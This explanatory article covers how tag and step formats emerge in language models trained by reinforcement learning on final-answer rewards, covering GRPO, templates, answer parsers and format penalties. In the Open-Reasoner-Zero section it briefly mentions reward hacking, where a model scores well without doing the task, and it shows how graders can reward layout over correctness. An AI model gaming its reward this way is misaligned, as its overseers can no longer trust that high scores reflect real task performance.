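# How structured reasoning formats emerge in language models rewarded only for final answers

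## What is being rewarded, and what counts as a reasoning format

A reasoning format is a recurring visible layout in the text a language model writes before its answer, such as reasoning between a pair of tags, numbered steps, headings, or a plan at the top. Models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics and code very often write this way. The reward in such training frequently depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so it does not directly score the format. In that case, either someone introduced the format another way, or training favoured it without being designed to. Distinguishing these explanations requires some knowledge of what the reward depends on.

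### Base models, rollouts and rewards

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. This repeats until the model produces a stop marker or the text reaches its length limit.

A base model has learned only to predict how text continues, so it may well follow a bare exam question with another exam question. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested several base models on 500 competition problems and found that DeepSeek-V3-Base was the least inclined to answer when given the question alone. The usual remedy is a prompt template, fixed text around each question that makes an answer the natural continuation.

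In reinforcement learning, the model writes several complete responses to a question (each one is a rollout), a program scores them, and an update to the model's weights makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. Zero RL applies this process directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an outcome reward as 1 when a verifier accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise, while a process reward scores the intermediate steps. Outcome-only reinforcement learning uses only outcome rewards. These rewards are easy to compute when a program can check the answer, but they don't show which step led to success or failure. Liu and colleagues point out that if a base model never samples a response that reaches the right answer, training has no signal to work with.

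### How one number reaches every token

The usual algorithm is GRPO, Group Relative Policy Optimization, or some variant of it; that was still so in October 2026, according to Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. DeepSeek's researchers introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how well a response ought to do. GRPO drops that network and compares several rollouts for the same question with one another. The advantage of rollout i is

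Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean R) / std R

where Rᵢ is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation run over the group.

Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of +1 and a wrong one gets −1. If one of five rollouts is correct, the mean reward is −0.6 and the sample standard deviation is about 0.89. The correct rollout is 1.6 above the mean, and each wrong one is 0.4 below it. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation gives an advantage of +1.79 for the correct rollout and −0.45 for each wrong one. If four are correct instead, each correct rollout gets +0.45 and the wrong one gets −1.79. The rarer outcome therefore gets a stronger push per rollout, toward a rare success or away from a rare failure.

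Rewards of 1 and 0 give the same advantages as +1 and −1, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes any shift or rescaling. Some papers, including *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026), use the population standard deviation, which divides by the group size instead of the group size minus one. The advantages in the first example would then be +2.00 and −0.50.

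The advantages in a group always sum to zero. If all five rollouts are correct, or all five wrong, every advantage is zero and the question teaches nothing on that pass. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator so as not to divide by zero.)

The advantage then sets the size and direction of the weight update. Stripped to its core, in the form that *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) uses, the update for one question is

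Σᵢ Σₜ Aᵢ · ∇ log π(token t of rollout i, given everything before it)

Here π is the model's probability for the token, and ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to make that token more likely. The full algorithm also limits the size of each update and adds a KL penalty, which grows as the model drifts from a reference model. It averages over the length of each response, which introduces a length bias that Liu and colleagues identified.

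The advantage Aᵢ does not depend on the token position t, so every token in a rollout, including its formatting, shares one advantage. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) proves this for any reward that arrives only at the end. It also points out that when a single good step in the middle produces the right answer, training reinforces every other token equally, "including irrelevant preamble and filler". In the example with one success, if the correct rollout opened with a heading, the heading would get the same +1.79 advantage as the multiplication that solved the problem.

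Over many questions, a token with no connection to success receives positive and negative advantages that roughly cancel, so training doesn't consistently favor it. But a heading that tends to appear in correct rollouts will become more likely, whether it helped produce the answer or only appeared alongside whatever did.

### Three kinds of format

The things people call "structured reasoning" differ enough that lumping them together causes trouble. Here is an invented response to a question about the price of five pens, when twelve cost 18 dollars:

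> ‹think›
>
> Plan: get the price of one pen first, then scale up.
>
> Step 1: 18 ÷ 12 = 1.50, so one pen costs 1.50 dollars.
>
> Step 2: 5 × 1.50 = 7.50.
>
> Quick check: five pens are a bit under half of twelve, and 7.50 is a bit under half of 18. Good, I can answer.
>
> ‹/think›
>
> ‹answer›7.50‹/answer›

The words in angle brackets are delimiter tags, which mark where a part of the response begins and ends. Developers like them because a program can find them and then hide the reasoning from a user or extract the answer for grading.

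Step markers include labels such as "Step 1" and "Step 2", and numbered headings in longer responses. They divide the reasoning for a reader, but a grader that checks only the final answer does not use them.

The plan and the quick check are self-generated guidance, text in which the model plans, gives itself hints or assesses its progress before going on. This guidance is harder to classify as a format than the others because it has content as well as a position in the response. It counts as one here because responses repeatedly open with a plan or close with a check, whatever the problem. The plan also becomes part of the text from which the model predicts every later token, so it could in principle change what follows. Tags and step markers enter the context too, but they contain much less information about how to solve the problem.

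### Four places a format can come from

The simplest explanation for a format is that the prompt shows it. If the template describes a pair of tags, a base model will often copy them before any RL training. The template in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an open-source zero-RL project, also ends with the opening think tag, so the model never has to produce it.

A format reward is extra reward for following a prescribed layout, whether or not the answer is correct. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which reports zero RL on a trillion-parameter model, defines the reward as the sum of two terms: 0 or 1 for accuracy, and 0 or 1 for using think and answer tags as required. Under GRPO, if five rollouts all get the answer wrong, an outcome-only reward produces no update. If one of the five uses the proper tags, adding the format term makes the rewards 1, 0, 0,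 0 and 0, and that wrong answer receives an advantage of +1.79, the same as the lone correct answer in the earlier example.

A grader can also require a format without rewarding it separately. If the answer parser, the part of the grader that locates the final answer, looks only between answer tags, a correct answer outside them scores zero. Hu and colleagues used no format reward, but their reward function extracts the text between the answer tags and compares it with the reference. The responses soon followed the layout almost automatically. Reward depends even more on format in *InftyThink+* (2026), where the model reasons in rounds and software must split each round's output into reasoning and a summary to build the next prompt. If the layout breaks, the loop stops and the rollout never reaches an answer. The paper concludes that a separate format reward would be largely redundant.

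Some formats have none of these sources. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a hybrid model whose thinking and non-thinking modes share the same weights, in its non-thinking mode. In that mode, the template closes the reasoning block before the model starts writing. The reward does not depend on the closing think tag, and the original model never wrote the tag in 1,260 non-thinking responses. When the researchers tripled the weight change from training, the tag appeared in 51% of responses. The model had already used the tag in its thinking mode, but nothing in this prompt, reward or parser called for it.

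The four can overlap. Hu and colleagues' answer tags come from both the prompt and the parser, and measuring which contributed more requires experiments that change one at a time. "None of these" is a residual category, so establishing it requires the template, the reward and the grading code; the responses alone are not enough.

Papers in this area use "emergent" loosely enough to cover all four. Tang and colleagues list "structured formatting" among the behaviours their model developed spontaneously, although they rewarded tags throughout. They mostly mean headings such as "Step 1" and "Step 2", though, which no reward covered. But they also prompted the model to "reason step by step", which is at least a hint to use such headings. I would put the headings somewhere between the prompt and none of these.

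Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, find that researchers use "emergent" for language models in two main senses: sudden jumps in accuracy as models grow, and abilities that nobody explicitly trained for. They also observe that people rarely call engineered systems emergent, because their properties "arise by design". A tag that the template specifies or the reward favors also arises by design. In the strict sense, then, a format is emergent only if it has none of the three deliberate sources. Krakauer and colleagues would also require evidence of new and more compact representations inside the network, which counting tags or headings cannot provide.

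### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The argument over emergent formats started with DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained it with GRPO directly from DeepSeek-V3-Base for 10,400 steps, sampling 16 responses to each of 32 questions per step. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the reward in its introduction as "solely based on the correctness of final predictions".

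DeepSeek combined an accuracy reward and a format reward with equal weight. For mathematics, the accuracy reward was 1 if the answer matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The format reward was for putting the reasoning inside think tags, which the template had already described. The template presents an assistant who "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind", names the think and answer tags, and shows the pattern to follow. For mathematics problems, the model also had to give its final answer in a specified form, such as inside a box, so that the checker could find it.

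R1-Zero's tags were not emergent in the strict sense, because the prompt showed them and the model was rewarded for using them. R1-Zero is therefore poor evidence that models discover think tags on their own. DeepSeek's researchers deliberately constrained only the layout so they could watch the content develop by itself.

R1-Zero is easy to confuse with DeepSeek-R1, the later and better-known model, but the two differ in where their step markers could come from. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on prepared examples before its reinforcement learning, and a prompt used to generate some of those examples contains a sample solution with steps labeled "Step 1" and "Step 2". R1 may therefore number its steps in imitation of those examples. Zero RL skips this fine-tuning, so it is the cleaner setting for studying where a format comes from.

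R1-Zero's self-checking qualifies as emergent by the strict test, because the template never mentioned checking, no reward term covered it, and the parser did not require it. As training went on, the responses grew longer and the model more often went back over its own work. One intermediate version stopped in the middle of an equation to write "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." Use of the word "wait" in such passages rose suddenly at one point in training.

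Even if a format was not rewarded, it may have existed before reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had not yet had any such training, and found that it already wrote things like "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." A likely reason is that the pretraining data included a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, according to DeepSeek's appendix.

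Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, have since tested this in 18 zero-RL runs starting from base models that did not use the word "wait". Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, and in 17 of the 18 runs the models still almost never used the word. Open-Reasoner-Zero's 32-billion-parameter model improved from 10.8% to 91.4% but wrote "wait" only four times in about 2.4 million tokens.

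Where the word does become common, it mostly comes from training data. In OLMo-3, an open model whose developers released its intermediate stages, the rate rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per thousand tokens during mid-training, a later phase of text prediction before any reinforcement learning. Zero RL on the finished base model then raised it from about 5 to nearly 13. The same seems to have happened with R1-Zero, with the base model already having the habit and training on correct answers making it frequent.

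## Why reward on the final answer produces intermediate text

When the reward depends only on the final answer, a correct answer earns the same reward whether the model gives it immediately or writes two pages first. Text before the answer can therefore increase the reward only by changing the answer. Several theoretical papers from 2025 and 2026 work out when intermediate text has this effect and when reinforcement learning will find such text.

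### Actions that earn nothing

*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) starts from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of reinforcement learning. An agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, shrinks a reward for every step the agent waits for it. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and the value v of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there if it follows that policy.

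A thought Markov decision process adds a second state τ, the thought state, and a set of thought actions. A thought action changes only τ and earns no reward, whereas an ordinary action changes only the outside world and may earn reward. The policy depends on both states, so a change in τ can change what the agent does next.

In a language model, ordinary actions are the tokens the grader scores, and thought actions are the rest. If the answer parser extracts only the text between answer tags, everything the model writes between think tags is a thought action. The thought state is the ungraded text so far.

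Hanna and Corrado prove that an optimal policy never takes a thought action. If a policy took k thought actions before any other action, its value would be γᵏ times the value at the thought state where it takes that other action. Taking that action immediately would earn the same reward k steps sooner, so the policy would not be optimal.

A policy that is not yet optimal can still gain from thinking. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by comparing the available actions, on the assumption that the policy stays as it is afterwards. In world state s, a thought action that leads from τ to τ′ is worth γ · v(s, τ′). Improvement selects it only if this is more than any ordinary action is worth, and that requires

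v(s, τ′) > v(s, τ)

The policy must already do better after the thought than before it, by enough to cover the delay.

The paper's example is an agent in a corridor of ten squares, with a reward at the right-hand end and two thought states the agent can switch between. The initial policy always walks left, away from the reward, in the first thought state and always walks right in the second. After one round of improvement, an agent in the first thought state switches to the second and then walks to the reward. After four rounds, it walks straight to the reward from nearby squares but still switches first when it is far away. After ten rounds, it no longer switches. The initial policy could already reach the reward from the second thought state, and switching let the agent use that behavior.

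To check whether language models are in a similar position, Hanna and Corrado asked eleven of them to add five four-digit numbers. In one condition, the prompt ended at the equals sign. In the other, it continued with the running totals, leaving only the last addition. Every model was more accurate with the totals. Accuracy rose from 5.1% to 96.1% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 0.3% to 28.5% for Tulu-2-7b, which gained the least. Because the researchers supplied correct running totals, the test shows that the right text would help these models, but not how often they would write it.

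That frequency matters because training can reinforce only what the model samples. Let p₀ be the chance of success without the thought, p₁ the chance with it, and p_c the chance that the model produces the thought. Hanna and Corrado show that thought actions make rewarded behavior easier to find by sampling if p_c · p₁ > p₀. With the Qwen2.5-7B figures, the model would have to write correct running totals in a little over 5% of its responses to meet this condition.

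The training experiment used a small agent on a 5×5 grid, not the language models. In the pretraining data, an agent output the letter A or B and then usually walked to the corresponding corner. The new task was to visit one corner and then the other, with a reward only on completion. The agent that could output letters learned much faster than an identical one that could not, and agents without pretraining never learned. A trained agent output A, walked to the first corner, output B and walked to the second.

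The result that an optimal agent stops thinking depends on discounting later rewards. The GRPO update described earlier has no discount, so a correct answer after 2,000 tokens of reasoning earns the same reward as an immediate one. The result also assumes that a policy can take the best action in every state. Nearly all language models are transformers, which do a fixed amount of computation per token, and for some questions that is not enough to produce the answer directly.

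### Following a chain

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, analyze a task with this property. The prompt contains the edges of two separate chains in shuffled order, followed by a starting vertex. (A vertex is a numbered point, and an edge is an arrow from one vertex to the next.) The model has to name the last vertex of the chain that contains the starting vertex. Here is an example with four vertices in each chain:

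> Edges: 2→6, 7→1, 8→2, 1→5, 6→4, 3→7
>
> Start: 3

The edges 3→7, 7→1 and 1→5 lead from 3 to 5. No edge leaves 5, so 5 is the answer. The other chain is 8→2→6→4. The model writes one vertex at a time, and the response stops as soon as it writes the end of either chain, here 5 or 4. That vertex counts as its answer.

| Response | Route | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 1, 5 | Follows the chain | 1 |
| 7, 3, 7, 1, 5 | Steps back once, then follows the chain | 1 |
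| 5 | Jumps to the correct end | 1 |
| 7, 6, 4 | Crosses to the other chain | 0 |

Jumping straight to the end works here, but no transformer of fixed depth can do it reliably once the chains are long enough. For any number of layers, Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that there is a chain length n, a distribution of starting positions and a constant c > 0 such that, whatever the weights,

expected reward for a one-token answer ≤ 1 − c

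The proof relies on complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computation they require. If a transformer with a fixed number of layers writes only one token, it can compute only functions in TC⁰, roughly those that constant-depth circuits can compute. Finding the end of a chain is at least as hard as the hardest problems in NC¹, a class whose circuits may get deeper as the input grows. The theorem assumes that the two classes differ, as is widely conjectured, and that the weights have limited numerical precision. The theorem does not rule out a one-token answer for short chains like those in the example.

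Writing out the vertices removes the obstacle, because the network runs again after each vertex, with the vertices written so far in its input. One layer is then enough. Its attention mechanism, which weighs earlier tokens to predict the next one, puts the most weight on the edge that leaves the current vertex, and the layer copies that edge's endpoint to the output. For any ε > 0, some choice of parameters gives an expected reward above 1 − ε and makes the network follow the chain directly with probability at least 1 − ε.

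A high reward does not require this route, though. Ran-Milo and colleagues also construct weights with which the model usually steps backward, occasionally steps forward and almost never crosses to the other chain, so it moves back and forth along the correct chain until it happens to reach the end. For any length k, and any ε and δ above zero, such a model can receive a reward above 1 − ε while writing more than k vertices with probability above 1 − δ.

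### Why training needs easy questions

Whether training finds the direct route depends on where the training questions start. If Q(i) is the probability that a question starts at position i of an n-vertex chain, the s-simplicity mass is

Q(n − s) + … + Q(n − 1)

The s-simplicity mass is the share of questions that start within s steps of the end. Suppose the chains have four vertices and questions start equally often at each of the first three. A third of the questions then need only one step, so the 1-simplicity mass is 1/3, and the 2-simplicity mass is 2/3.

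Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that if a share c > 0 of the training questions start within a fixed distance s of the end, the model learns to step forward with probability at least 1 − ε after a training time of

t = O(n² / (c · ε²))

It then does so at every step and from every starting position, including positions farther from the end than any in training. The proof also requires all the other training questions to start at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, though the researchers believe this condition is unnecessary.

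Without easy questions, the training time needed to learn anything grows exponentially with the length n of the chain. Suppose every question starts more than a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end. Then the model's distribution over responses stays within ε of its initial distribution until training time reaches ε² · exp(κn), where κ > 0 does not depend on n. The distance here is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

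The reason is that a distant start turns the reward into something close to a coin flip. Early in training, the model sometimes makes a long jump, which changes its distance from the end by two steps or more. After such a jump it is equally likely to finish on either chain. If h is the probability of a long jump before the response ends, and S₀ is the success rate without one, the overall success rate is

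S = (1 − h) · S₀ + h / 2

A simplified model steps forward with probability 0.6 and otherwise makes a long jump, which leads to a correct answer half the time. One step from the end, it succeeds 80% of the time. Fourteen steps away, it avoids jumping with a probability of only 0.6¹⁴, or 0.08%, so it succeeds 50.04% of the time. If an update raises the forward probability to 0.61, the success rate rises by half a percentage point from one step away, but by only about a hundredth of a point from fourteen. About half the responses that start fourteen steps away still earn a reward, but those rewards carry almost no information about which steps were good.

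Training on easy questions helps the model answer hard ones because it uses the same weights to look up the next edge at every position. Once the model reliably takes the last step of a chain, it can also take the first step of a long one.

The formula also suggests why training produces direct routes rather than wandering ones. As long as the model sometimes jumps, each extra step is another chance to end up on the wrong chain, so detours lower the success rate even though the reward doesn't penalize length. The directness doesn't come entirely from training, though, because the theorem assumes that the base model already steps forward more often than backward.

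The setting is also far simpler than a real language model. The transformer has one layer and uses linear attention, which uses raw attention scores instead of converting them into weights that add up to one, as standard transformers do. Training changes only those scores and uses exact gradients, so there is no sampling noise. A mask on the output restricts the model to writing vertices and prevents it from writing the same vertex twice in a row.

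### Experiments on chains and equations

Ran-Milo and colleagues dropped several of these assumptions in their experiments on the same task. They kept the single linear layer but trained all its weights from tiny random values, using sampled responses. The training questions started equally often at every position except the end.

| Vertices per chain | Correct answers | Solved by the direct route |
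|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 100% | 99.3% |
| 12 | 99.3% | 94.2% |

These results support the theory, but training may not fully explain why the models took the direct route. The experiments capped responses at n + 1 tokens, which ruled out long detours.

In a second experiment with twelve-vertex chains, every training question needed at most four steps. The trained model solved every test question by the direct route, including those that needed up to eleven steps. That is better than the 94.2% in the table, where the training data included long questions.

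The researchers then trained two real language models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, for 800 GRPO updates each, with eight responses per question. Each question gives a shuffled list of equations for 15 variables that can be 0 or 1, such as x₉ = (x₆ + x₁₅) mod 2, where "mod 2" means the remainder after division by 2. It also gives the value of at least one variable and asks for the value of another. The number of steps is the length of the longest path of dependencies from a known variable to the requested one. The researchers tested each model on 1,000 questions that needed 14 steps.

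| Steps in training questions | Qwen accuracy | Llama accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 14 only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| 1 to 14 | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| 1 to 9 | 91.6% | 98.6% |

Guessing is right 50% of the time, so training on the hardest questions alone taught the models almost nothing, even though those were the questions in the test. Training on questions of at most nine steps worked nearly as well as training on the full range.

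Mixed data are also more varied, and that variety could explain the improvement. Ran-Milo and colleagues tested this by comparing two training sets, each with three difficulty levels that included the hardest. Training on levels 5, 10 and 15 gave 96.8% accuracy on the hardest questions, while training on levels 13, 14 and 15 gave 52.9%. They found the same pattern with a 100-million-parameter model that had learned from worked solutions of up to ten arithmetic operations. On problems with twenty operations, its pass@128 (the probability that at least one of 128 sampled responses is correct) was 80.2% when the four training levels began at ten operations and 48.2% when they began at seventeen.

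The equation experiments are good evidence that easy questions matter, but they don't test whether a model would start writing intermediate text unasked. The prompt included an instruction to show reasoning in think tags, and the response began with the opening tag already in place. The reward also depended on the output format. The models still had to learn a procedure to write inside the tags.

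### What else training needs

The same difficulty arises with standard attention. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies a transformer that can already perform any single operation but has to learn which one comes next in a sequence. It learns short sequences from outcome rewards, but beyond a critical length, the gradient at the start of training shrinks exponentially as the sequence grows. Supervised training on the intermediate results avoids this problem because every step receives its own feedback.

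Huang and colleagues also find that learning depends on the spacing between difficulty levels. If problems at each level are only a few times longer than those at the last, progress on one level soon carries over to the next. If the gaps are large, the model masters one level, makes almost no progress on the next for a long time, and then improves suddenly. Their experiments on multiplying numbers of various lengths followed this pattern, except that when the lengths were widely spaced, the model never made much progress on some of the harder problems.

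Even a good spread of questions does not guarantee that training reinforces the right steps. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, derive a condition for a single intermediate step, in a simplified model that chooses among skills it already has. They define the task-advantage ratio

ρ = P(correct answer | model takes the step) / P(correct answer | model does not take it)

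On average, training makes the step more likely if ρ is above 1 and less likely if ρ is below 1. Both probabilities depend on what the model tends to do in the rest of the response, so ρ can be below 1 even for a step that belongs to a perfect solution.

One of their examples shows how training can settle on the worse answer. The prompt is the digit 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits. The grader accepts "1, 1" after either prompt, but accepts "2, 2" only after the prompt 1. Always writing "1, 1" therefore earns full reward, while always writing "2, 2" succeeds half the time. Suppose the base model writes 1 with probability p at each position, and 2 otherwise. If its first digit is 1, it succeeds with probability p, because the second digit must also be 1. If its first digit is 2, it succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2, because the prompt must be 1 and the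 second digit must be 2. Starting with 1 is therefore more likely to succeed only when p > 1/3. Below that, training converges on "2, 2" and a 50% success rate, even though the model can write "1, 1".

The base model matters in the same way for parity, the question of whether a selection of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. Barzilai and colleagues consider a model that has to discover which of d bits count, and that initially includes or ignores each bit at random. The ratio for a correct choice then exceeds 1 by only 1/2^(d−1), because one correct choice helps only if all the others are correct too, so learning takes exponentially long. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) instead starts with transformers pretrained on many short parity answers and a few long ones that work through the bits. When the long examples were scarce and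 the inputs large, pretraining alone failed, but reinforcement learning on correctness then quickly raised accuracy, and the responses became longer.

The parity result explains most clearly here why outcome rewards make responses longer. The model could already produce long responses, and they were correct more often. Whether reinforcement learning can also create procedures that the base model lacks is a separate dispute.

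### Useful steps without a format

These theories explain why a model writes intermediate steps that make a correct answer more likely, but not why it uses think tags, headings or any particular wording. In the chain task, the model can write only vertices, so it cannot choose headings or phrasing. In the grid experiment, the letters A and B worked because pretraining had associated them with the two corners, and any other two symbols would have worked as well if pretraining had associated them with the corners instead.

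The equation task allows more variation, as two sample responses from Ran-Milo and colleagues show. Qwen's begins with "Starting from the known values" and mostly computes forward from there. Llama's also states the known value early, but then lists equations that each depend on the next until it reaches one it can compute, and fills in the numbers in reverse order. It does this twice before computing the requested variable. Both answers are correct and would earn the same reward. The need for intermediate results explains why both responses contain them, but the layout must depend on something else, such as the prompt, the grader or earlier training.

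## How prompts, answer graders and format rewards bring in tags

Delimiter tags are the easiest format to trace to a source, because researchers write the prompt, the answer parser and any format reward before training begins. Any of the three can produce tags on its own, but each has side effects. For example, a prompt template can make a capable base model look incapable, and a format reward can teach a model to avoid correct answers. Some of these effects are large enough to change what researchers conclude from a training run.

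### What a template does before training

Liu and colleagues gave six base models the same questions with three different prompts. Their R1 template closely follows DeepSeek's wording for R1-Zero and ends with an opening think tag. The Qwen-Math template contains chat markers and an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a LaTeX box. The third prompt was the question alone.

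To measure whether the models tried to answer, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini classify each response as either an answer, whether good or bad, or a continuation of the text. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with the R1 template than with the bare question. The Qwen2.5 models answered most often, 100% of the time, with no template.

The accuracy of two Qwen models, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, follows the same pattern:

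| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 33.1% | 38.2% |
| Qwen-Math template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| Four worked examples, then the question | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| R1 template | 7.9% | 0.0% |

These models had not yet undergone reinforcement learning, so only the text around the question differs from row to row. On MATH-500, the 7B model scored 69.0% with the bare question and 0.0% with the R1 template. It could still do the mathematics, so it either stopped producing answers or wrote them where the grader did not find them. The accuracy figures don't distinguish between these failures.

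Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained these models on questions and answers joined into continuous text. If so, a bare question would look like the start of a familiar kind of document, unlike a description of an assistant with think tags. This hypothesis fits both the answering rates and the accuracy.

They then trained the 1.5B model with each of the three prompts. Given a suitable set of training questions, every version reached about 40%. The run with the R1 template gained about 32 percentage points, and the run with the bare question gained about 7. Roughly 25 points of the larger gain therefore only recovered the performance lost by adding the template. The researchers write that templates destroy the ability "before RL reconstructing it".

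The choice of training questions mattered more when the template suited the model poorly. With the R1 template, narrow question sets led to lower accuracy. With the Qwen-Math template, training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems much easier than the test questions, gave the best final result and nearly doubled test accuracy. Grade-school problems seem unlikely to teach competition mathematics, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the training mostly reinforced reasoning the model could already do.

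This warning applies mainly to attempts to reproduce R1-Zero with Qwen2.5 models, which most early attempts used. It doesn't cast doubt on R1-Zero's own improvement, because R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, answered more questions with the R1 template than without it.

### A parser as a hidden format reward

A template makes tags likely, but training can still make them rarer. In Open-Reasoner-Zero, the answer parser prevents that. The parser that Hu and colleagues used reads only the text between the answer tags, so their reward, nominally for correctness alone, is really a product:

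reward = (1 if the parser finds an answer in the tags, else 0) × (1 if that answer is correct, else 0)

Suppose a model solves half its questions and uses the tags 40% of the time, whether or not it is right. Its average reward is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If it learns to use the tags every time, the average rises to 0.5 without any improvement in its mathematics. Solving every question while still using the tags 40% of the time would raise the average only to 0.4, so at this stage the model gains more reward from learning to use the tags than from learning all the mathematics.

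The same thing happens within a group of rollouts. If three of five rollouts are correct but only one has its answer between the tags, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Under GRPO, the tagged answer gets an advantage of +1.79, and the two other correct answers get −0.45, the same as the wrong ones. Hu and colleagues used PPO. With their settings, the advantage is the final reward minus the second network's estimate, so a correct answer outside the tags still counts as a failure.

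This is also an extreme case of the task-advantage ratio that Barzilai, Wolf and Basri use, which is the chance of success with a step divided by the chance without it. Without the answer tags, the chance of a reward is zero, so the ratio for the tags is infinite, which is higher than for any step of mathematical reasoning.

Hu and colleagues were surprised that, with their prompt, even the base model produced well-formatted responses with high probability. Early training soon reinforced this behavior. The prompt describes both pairs of tags, then repeats the pattern with an instruction that the answer must go inside the answer tags.

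The prompt and the parser are both needed here. The prompt makes the tags common enough to appear in the model's samples, and the parser then makes them necessary for reward.

One advantage of a parser over an explicit format reward is that tags around a wrong answer earn nothing. The pressure to use tags therefore depends on how often the model is right. Hu and colleagues say their preliminary experiments showed that more complicated reward functions were unnecessary and left room for reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing the task.

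The parser looks only for the answer tags, so it does not by itself explain the think tags. The template supplies the opening think tag and describes the closing one, which the reward does not require. Because the pattern in the prompt puts the closing think tag right before the opening answer tag, a response that contains one will usually contain the other, and training would then reinforce both. Testing this would require a parser that accepts the answer anywhere in the response. "No format reward" describes how the researchers wrote the reward function and is poor evidence that the format went unrewarded.

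### Penalties for a missing format

An explicit format reward can penalize formatting errors more harshly than a parser does. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained ten base models from several families, normally giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In a separate comparison, it gave −1 to any response that didn't follow a required format, such as a boxed final answer.

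A format penalty can train the model away from correct reasoning when the answer isn't boxed. Suppose four of five rollouts box a wrong answer, and the fifth reaches the right answer but doesn't box it. If a boxed wrong answer earns 0 and an unboxed answer earns −1, the correct solution gets an advantage of −1.79 and each wrong one gets +0.45. With a reward for correctness alone, the correct solution's advantage would have been +1.79.

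The schemes differ mainly in how they score a response that gets one thing right and the other wrong:

| Response | Parser only (Hu and colleagues) | Penalty (Zeng and colleagues) | Sum of two rewards (Tang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, right format | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong, right format | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Correct, wrong format | 0 | −1 | 1, if the grader finds the answer |
| Wrong, wrong format | 0 | −1 | 0 |

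The penalty makes a correct answer in the wrong format score lower than an incorrect answer in the required format. This does little harm to a model that already follows the format, but many base models don't follow it at first.

Llama-3.1-8B was one of these. With the penalty, its responses quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate, and training eventually collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format from the start and did well for a while, but later its accuracy fell and its reasoning became much shorter. The example above explains Llama's failure well but Qwen's less well, since a model that nearly always uses the box should seldom lose a correct answer to the penalty. Zeng and colleagues attribute both failures to restricted exploration, meaning the model tries fewer ways of solving a problem.

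They advise keeping answers checkable while leaving the model as much freedom as possible, and they applied this to the prompt as well. Complex prompts often made training unstable for models that were bad at following instructions, so they gave simpler prompts to Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and the two smallest Qwen models.

### Tags that a search agent needs

A format penalty can also do damage when the tags have a function. In *MEM1*, Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns. Each task combined two questions from existing datasets, and many of the questions needed more than one search.

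Each turn, the model writes a running summary between think tags, then either a search query between search tags or its final answers between answer tags. The software needs these tags to distinguish a query from an answer. It runs any query and returns the results between information tags. (The paper's main text uses other names for some of these tags.) The software then deletes the older turns, so the latest summary must contain everything the model will still need from them.

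The normal reward was one point per correct answer, up to two. Mismatched tags or the wrong number of answers scored zero, so the outcome reward already depended on format, as in Open-Reasoner-Zero. In the comparison run, Zhou and colleagues also ended the turn and subtracted a point whenever the model failed to use the expected tags.

The penalty made training converge faster, but to a worse result. On the two-question test, the final model averaged 0.466 correct answers out of two, compared with 0.709 without the penalty, so even the better model got only about a third right. The penalized model's context was also shorter, peaking at an average of 515 tokens, compared with 640.

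Zhou and colleagues suggest that the penalty taught the model the syntax quickly but kept it from exploring better ways to reason and to summarize what it had found. A more specific mechanism, suggested by the run without the penalty, is that each extra search gives the model another chance to break the format. In that run, only about 55% of the model's actions were valid for the first 50 steps. If each turn were valid independently with that probability, a two-turn response would have no errors 30% of the time, and a five-turn response only 5% of the time.

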